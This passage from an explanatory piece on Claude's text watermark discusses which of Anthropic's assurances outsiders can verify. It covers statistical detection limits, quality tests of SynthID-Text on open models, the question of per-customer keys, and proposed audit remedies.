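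The same shift would rule out undetectability, which must hold even when the provider keeps using the same key. If a few thousand requests about fruit can reveal the watermark, then an efficient test for it exists. An undetectable scheme would use fresh random values for each answer, so the share of kiwis after a given digit would stay at its original value.

An outsider could test the average if the provider offered marked and unmarked versions of the same model. Sonnet 5's shifts have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points across final digits, so averaging over nine contexts leaves a standard error of about 7 points. Reducing that to 1 point would take around 400 contexts, even if the auditor measured each one perfectly, and the result would be good evidence about only one word in one kind of sentence.

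### Which assurances outsiders can verify

*Watermarks Without Verification* sorts the claims about Claude's watermark by what it would take to settle them. The table covers Anthropic's main assurances.

| Assurance | Evidence that would settle it | Who can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| The watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens | Character-by-character inspection and token counts | Anyone, today |
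| Readers can't notice it, and quality doesn't change | Matched answers from the deployed model with the watermark on and off | Anthropic |
| It survives light editing but not a full rewrite | Standard editing tests on a detector that reports scores | Anthropic |
| It carries no information about users | An audit of how Anthropic creates and assigns keys | An independent auditor, with Anthropic's permission |

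Outsiders have inspected Claude's text for hidden characters, and the results agree with Anthropic's statement. To check quality, they can test the public SynthID-Text software on open models. *Watermarks Without Verification* compared three answers to each prompt: one with the watermark, one without it from the same random seed, and one without it from a different seed. Comparing the two unwatermarked answers shows how much ordinary runs differ.

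On 500 prose prompts, the watermark lowered perplexity by an average of 0.3% on both Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, well within the 5% margin set in advance. On 364 programming problems, Gemma's success rate was 61.4% without the watermark and 61.8% with it. Llama's fell from 63.8% to 60.7%, and the confidence interval extended slightly beyond the five-point margin, so the experiment didn't establish equivalence for Llama on code. These results don't show how Anthropic has configured its own version.

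The assurance about user information is the hardest to check. A provider could give every customer a different key and identify the source of a text by finding the key that matches, without hiding a message in the text. *Watermarks Without Verification* argues that no external test could distinguish this from using a single shared key.

Desyatirikov's results suggest this may be too pessimistic. Two customers could run the fruit test on the same model and compare their patterns. If the patterns clearly differed, the customers probably had different keys. Matching patterns would be weaker evidence, because the provider could add a second, customer-specific key with an effect too small for the test to detect. An outside test might therefore disprove a provider's assurance about user information, but could not prove it.

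*Watermarks Without Verification* proposes five remedies, two of which a provider could adopt on its own. It could release matched answers along with a detector that reports scores, and it could disclose the watermark's settings, including the version of SynthID-Text, its strength, and whether the software switches the watermark off for predictable text. Disclosing the settings would reveal nothing about the key, and the paper argues that it wouldn't make the watermark easier to remove, because paraphrasing works without knowing them. The other three remedies need wider cooperation: accredited audits of keys and detectors, a common evaluation protocol, and a shared way to query different providers' detectors.

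Matched answers are most convincing if the auditor chooses the prompts and randomly decides which answers carry the watermark, because otherwise the provider could select favorable examples. An auditor with access to the sampling code could also check that each tournament match has exactly two candidates and that masking covers repeated contexts. With logged token probabilities and the key, the auditor could recompute the watermarked probabilities for real answers and confirm that the live service follows the rule in the proof.
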